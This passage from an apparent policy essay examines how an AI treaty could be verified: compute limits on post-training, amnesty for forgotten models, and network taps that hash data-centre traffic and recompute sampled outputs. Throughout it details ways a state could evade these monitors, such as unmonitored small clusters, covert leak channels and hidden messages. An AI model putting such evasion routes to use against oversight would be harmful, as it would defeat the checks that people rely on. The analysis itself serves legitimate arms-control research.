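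The MIRI draft has a similar gap. It applies the limit of 10²³ FLOP to each post-training run and does not specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would total nine times the limit. Inspectors have to approve runs of that size and could refuse, but runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that can go unmonitored, could do 10²² FLOP in about a week. A developer could use them for a hundred consecutive runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would also total nine times the limit and take less than two years.

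*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from If Anyone Builds It, has the same limits but is weaker on the larger runs. It lets a developer go ahead if the treaty's agency has not replied within 30 days, unless the agency has asked for more time. A developer who submitted many small upgrades at once might get some through because the agency was too busy to reply.

A limit for each model over its whole life would close these gaps, at least for declared training. The Washington treaty's limit of 3,000 tons applied to each ship in this way. Inspectors could use a hash list to track each old model's total. After each update, the laboratory would submit the new hash and report the compute it had used, and inspectors would subtract that from the model's allowance. Forty updates of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP each would use 8 × 10²² of a 10²³ allowance and leave 2 × 10²². Without some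 such arrangement, a closed list would be too strict to work, because correcting a single error in a model would end its exemption.

The allowance would also have to shrink over time, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban research into such algorithms. It would also let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it. But no limit on compute would prevent a laboratory from training away an old model's safeguards, because that takes very little compute.

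### Forgotten models and late declarations

If the list of declared models were closed, a laboratory whose staff found an old checkpoint a year later would be in breach of the treaty, which would give the staff a reason to keep quiet about it. An amnesty for late declarations would remove that reason.

A party could abuse the amnesty by training a new model in secret and then claiming to have found it on an old disc. To stop parties from admitting only to what inspectors already know, as Syria's former government seems to have done, the treaty could refuse amnesty for a model or training run once inspectors have asked about it. However, a party may be able to guess what inspectors are about to ask and declare it first.

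Requiring proof of age for every model declared late would prevent some of the abuse, but honest parties would often fail such a test, since a forgotten model is likely to have poor records. A simpler rule would waive the punishment for declaring late but not exempt the model, which the party would have to delete in front of inspectors or leave in their custody. A party would then gain nothing by passing a new model off as a forgotten one. An honest laboratory would lose little, because it had been working without the model since before the list closed.

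## Checking which models run instead of which are held

A hidden model has to run on chips to answer questions or write software, and chips are much harder to hide than files. A treaty could therefore leave stored files uncounted and let inspectors check that monitored chips run only models on an approved list. The list would not have to be complete, because a party would have no right to run a model it had left off.

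Arms inspectors have worked in a similar way. After the United States and the Soviet Union banned their intermediate-range missiles in 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. The inspectors watched every truck that left the gate to make sure none carried a banned missile.

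### Hash everything, recompute a sample

Cankaya's 2026 working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes something comparable for data centres. Devices called network taps sit on every cable between the chips and the outside world. They hash all the data passing in either direction and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The data centre's owner keeps the data, along with a manifest identifying each stretch of traffic as, for example, a user's question or the model's answer.

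Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. For each one, the owner must bring the original data into a sealed room inside the data centre, together with the weights of the model that supposedly produced it. Computers in the room check the data against the hash, then run the model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output. If everything matches, only a confirmation leaves the room. An owner who cannot supply the data fails the check. If the outputs differ, either there was a technical fault or the owner misdescribed the computation, perhaps because a different model produced the recorded output.

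This method can catch models that a balance of computing would miss, because it doesn't depend on how much computing went into a hidden model or on whether the owner trained, bought or stole it. For example, if someone has trained away a declared model's safeguards, the altered model's answers will often differ from the original's.

An owner might try to disguise a hidden model's answer by telling a declared model to repeat it word for word. The recomputation would then succeed. But the answer would be part of the declared model's input, and the owner would have to show where that input came from. This is one reason to hash incoming data as well.

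As with reruns of training, rounding can cause small differences, in this case partly because a chip's results vary with the number of requests it handles at once. Cankaya argues that inspectors could reproduce a result exactly if the owner recorded that number and details such as the software versions and the type of chip.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A splitter made of fused glass fibres copies every message that the inspectors' devices send, so the owner can confirm that each one contains only the agreed hashes. In the sealed room, the owner, the inspectors and a third party each have their own computers, and no result leaves until all of them agree.

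The owner could still hide messages in the traffic itself, for instance in the random numbers that network protocols use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four colleagues, proposes a device that replaces these numbers with new random ones. Both sides contribute to the new numbers and commit to their contributions before revealing them, because a side that chose the numbers alone could hide messages in them.

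### What 3,000 checks can catch

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the outputs leaving a data centre come from an undeclared model. Each random check has a 99.9 per cent chance of picking some other output, so the chance that 3,000 checks catch at least one is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = about 95 per cent

If undeclared models produce 1 per cent of a data centre's outputs, inspectors need to check about 300 outputs at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one from an undeclared model. If the share is 0.01 per cent, they need to check about 30,000. These numbers hardly depend on how many outputs the data centre produces in total.

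The calculation assumes that the taps capture every output and that the inspectors recognise every mismatch. If they recognised only half of the mismatches, the chance of catching the model would fall to 78 per cent, and they would need about 6,000 checks to raise it back to 95 per cent. If the hidden model's outputs left through a cable with no tap, the inspectors would not find them however many checks they made.

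A small share of requests can also be a large number. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1 per cent of that is 17 million. If a hidden model gave a million answers a day, inspectors making 3,000 checks a day would have only a 16 per cent chance of catching it on the first day, but a 95 per cent chance within 17 days. Someone who needed only 10,000 answers, all on one day, would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of being caught.

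Even that risk might deter a government with a lot to lose from exposure. Cankaya relies on this kind of deterrence, since a party that wants to cheat in secret has to evade the inspectors every time.

False alarms could weaken the deterrent. At a hypothetical rate of one mismatch per 10,000 honest outputs, 3,000 checks a day would produce about 110 false alarms a year. A cheating party could then dismiss a real mismatch as another malfunction. But if inspectors treated every malfunction as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, and Cankaya cites the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons as a warning. He wants engineers to find out how often the system fails by accident before anyone relies on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous findings in stages, from a request for clarification to a temporary shutdown of the chips.

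### How much of the system exists

Nobody has built the whole system, but engineers already use some of its parts for other purposes.

| Part | Current state, according to Cankaya |
|---|---|
| Network taps | On sale. The Frankfurt stock exchange's operator used 60 devices to capture and timestamp its traffic |
| Fast hashing without software | Largely solved in research, but he knows of no commercial product |
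| Device that removes hidden messages | Researchers have built one from a programmable switch, but nobody has built the tamper-resistant version a treaty would probably need |
| Exact recomputation | Demonstrated on a model with 4 billion weights, using software that is not yet efficient |
| Sealed room | Inspectors have precedents from nuclear warhead checks, but none for AI |

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could back each other up: security features inside the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Cankaya's proposal mainly develops the network taps. Baker and colleagues warn that the most powerful taps, which would capture all communication between individual chips, need redesigned hardware. Cankaya mostly avoids this problem by tapping only the cables that lead out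 of a group of chips. This makes the system easier to install, but the taps cannot record what happens inside the group.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic, judging that inspectors could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors could verify, now or soon, how computing is divided between training and inference. Cankaya thinks such totals would not be enough to expose secret work, so he wants evidence of each computation.

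### Work that stays inside the building

A hidden model could run in a monitored data centre without sending anything out, for instance by generating training data for another model on the same chips. The taps would not detect this until someone tried to use the results elsewhere.

The owner would first have to get the model into the data centre, though. A one-terabyte file arriving through a tapped cable would leave hashes that the owner would have to explain. Storing the file on the data centre's discs before monitoring began would be easier.

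Inspectors might prevent this by filling each machine's memory and discs with random data and then asking for samples of it at unpredictable moments. A machine full of random data has no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for their discs. The technique is still experimental, and inspectors would have to check that the machine was not fetching the samples from somewhere else. It would let them say that particular machines held no hidden model on the first day, but they could not rule out one on a disc in another building.

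Information could also leave without using the cables, for example as radio signals or small changes in the power supply. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second than to stop them entirely. At one kilobit a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, but text could leak at about 20 words a second, faster than people normally read. The limit would therefore protect much better against theft of the weights than against someone getting advice from a hidden model.

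### A trillion weights on sixteen chips

The more serious gap is in the chips that nobody monitors. Under the MIRI draft agreement, parties have to register only clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them hold:

16 × 80 gigabytes = 1.28 terabytes

The whole model fits, leaving 0.28 terabytes for the text it is processing. At the power per chip calculated from OpenAI's 2023 figures, the cluster would draw about 30 kilowatts, which is unlikely to attract attention.

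It would be slow by commercial standards. A model does roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes, or 2 trillion here. Sixteen H100s have a combined top speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, but they would fall short of that because they would spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. If they achieved 1 to 10 per cent of it, they would write about 80 to 800 tokens a second, or roughly 5 to 50 million words a day. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token and would run faster.

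Such a cluster has too little computing power to serve the public. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had as much computing power as about 109,000 of them. The cluster also could not train a large successor. At the draft's estimate of 10²² FLOP a week, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 190 years.

But even the lowest estimate would supply 500 people with 10,000 words each per day. A military research team or a group of hackers might not need more. If the model could find weaknesses in another country's computer networks or help design a weapon, the state would benefit from a few good answers and could wait for them. A few copies would be far less useful for work that needs many copies, such as running thousands of experiments at once to speed up AI research. A state could also put several clusters in different buildings, unless the agreement counted them together.

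Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may not need to run at scale to be dangerous. They suggest that chip security features, or possibly network taps, could help contain such a model by keeping its weights encrypted so that only monitored chips could read them. This might work for a model trained under inspection, but if a model predates the treaty, inspectors would have to assume that someone could have kept an unencrypted copy.

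Lowering the limit below 16 chips would make such clusters illegal but not easy to find, and it would bring many more universities and small companies under inspection. How much the gap matters therefore depends on what the most capable hidden model could do for a small group, which inspectors cannot test without the model.

### What inspectors might learn

A hash list reveals very little about a laboratory, but checking its outputs requires permanent equipment in its data centres and access to its most valuable files. Governments may find output checks harder to accept than an inventory.

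*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, compares the problem with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union, which saw inspections as an espionage risk, offered three. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

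Daley's objection to monitoring large training runs applies at least as much to checks on outputs. The same data centre may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who examines its network traffic and chip use could learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for secret work. Even summary reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring data. The state also has to consider what better AI systems might later extract from the records it hands over today.

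He expects these fears to reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts access, which makes the other side less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use this doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Cankaya's design addresses part of this objection. Confidential data never leave the data centre, even in encrypted form, and the owner sees everything that the inspectors receive. The owner can also delay messages by random amounts so that their timing carries no information. The sealed room needs the strictest protection, because the inspectors' computers there work on the owner's weights and customer data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from this room could matter. For example, an inspector's computer could be programmed to send one bit by reporting a fault, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults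 to tolerate.

The hashes themselves are harder to keep from leaking information. If the taps produce one hash for every fixed amount of data, a rival who counts the hashes can see when the data centre is busy. Cankaya has not settled how much data each hash should cover.

Customers also have an interest in secrecy, since the owner has to keep their questions and answers in case an inspector asks for them. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the data only briefly, or letting large customers store their own. They estimate that storage costs around 0.01 per cent as much as running the model, so privacy is a bigger obstacle than expense.

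Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. They show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs, so an inspector's computer would never handle the weights. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 chips from a fleet of 200,000 could check about 11,000 requests a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules.

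But *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* finds that earlier proof systems can handle at most about 13 billion weights, less than a tenth the size of the largest GPT-3 model. The rounding of real AI chips is also hard to reproduce in the proofs. Daley acknowledges that such proofs can limit what an inspector learns, but adds that they cannot determine how much remaining risk a government should accept or who should judge a disputed result.

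Daley advises testing how much a system leaks before negotiators depend on it, including what a rival could learn by combining the answers to many questions. He considers it unproven that any system could separate evidence of compliance from secrets well enough to withstand a hostile state. For now, that seems a fair judgement of Cankaya's design too, since engineers have not yet built and attacked a complete version.

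### If a party leaves the treaty

Checks on running models can keep a hidden model off the monitored chips only while the treaty lasts. A party that withdraws and sends the inspectors home still has its data centres. It can copy the hidden model into one of them within minutes and could be running thousands of copies soon afterwards.

A party with no hidden model would have to train one, which for a large model takes about a month even on 100,000 H100s, plus the time to prepare the run. Other governments might notice in time to respond. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". If a model predates the treaty, the training and copying are finished before inspections begin.

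How much a hidden model is worth at that point depends on what the treaty allowed in the meantime. If the parties kept developing better models under supervision, a model hidden on the first day would soon be obsolete. If the treaty halted progress, as the MIRI draft would, the hidden model could still be among the most capable ten years later, though it would give its owner an advantage only if it was better than the models everyone was allowed to keep. A strict treaty therefore makes hidden weights more valuable and gives each party more reason to suspect the others of keeping some.

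A notice period before withdrawal would help, provided inspections continued until it ended. Other governments could use the time to prepare, but the departing party would still be ready to run its hidden model on the last day.

Baker and colleagues describe a stronger safeguard, in which chips slow down unless they regularly receive a digital licence. If a party left the treaty, its licences would stop and its data centres would soon be almost useless for running any large model, hidden or declared. This would require tamper-proof chips, which engineers do not yet know how to make reliably. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The scheme would also let whoever issued the licences shut down another country's AI industry. The licences could require the approval of several governments, but a state that feared a rival's inspectors would probably also object to giving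 that rival a vote.
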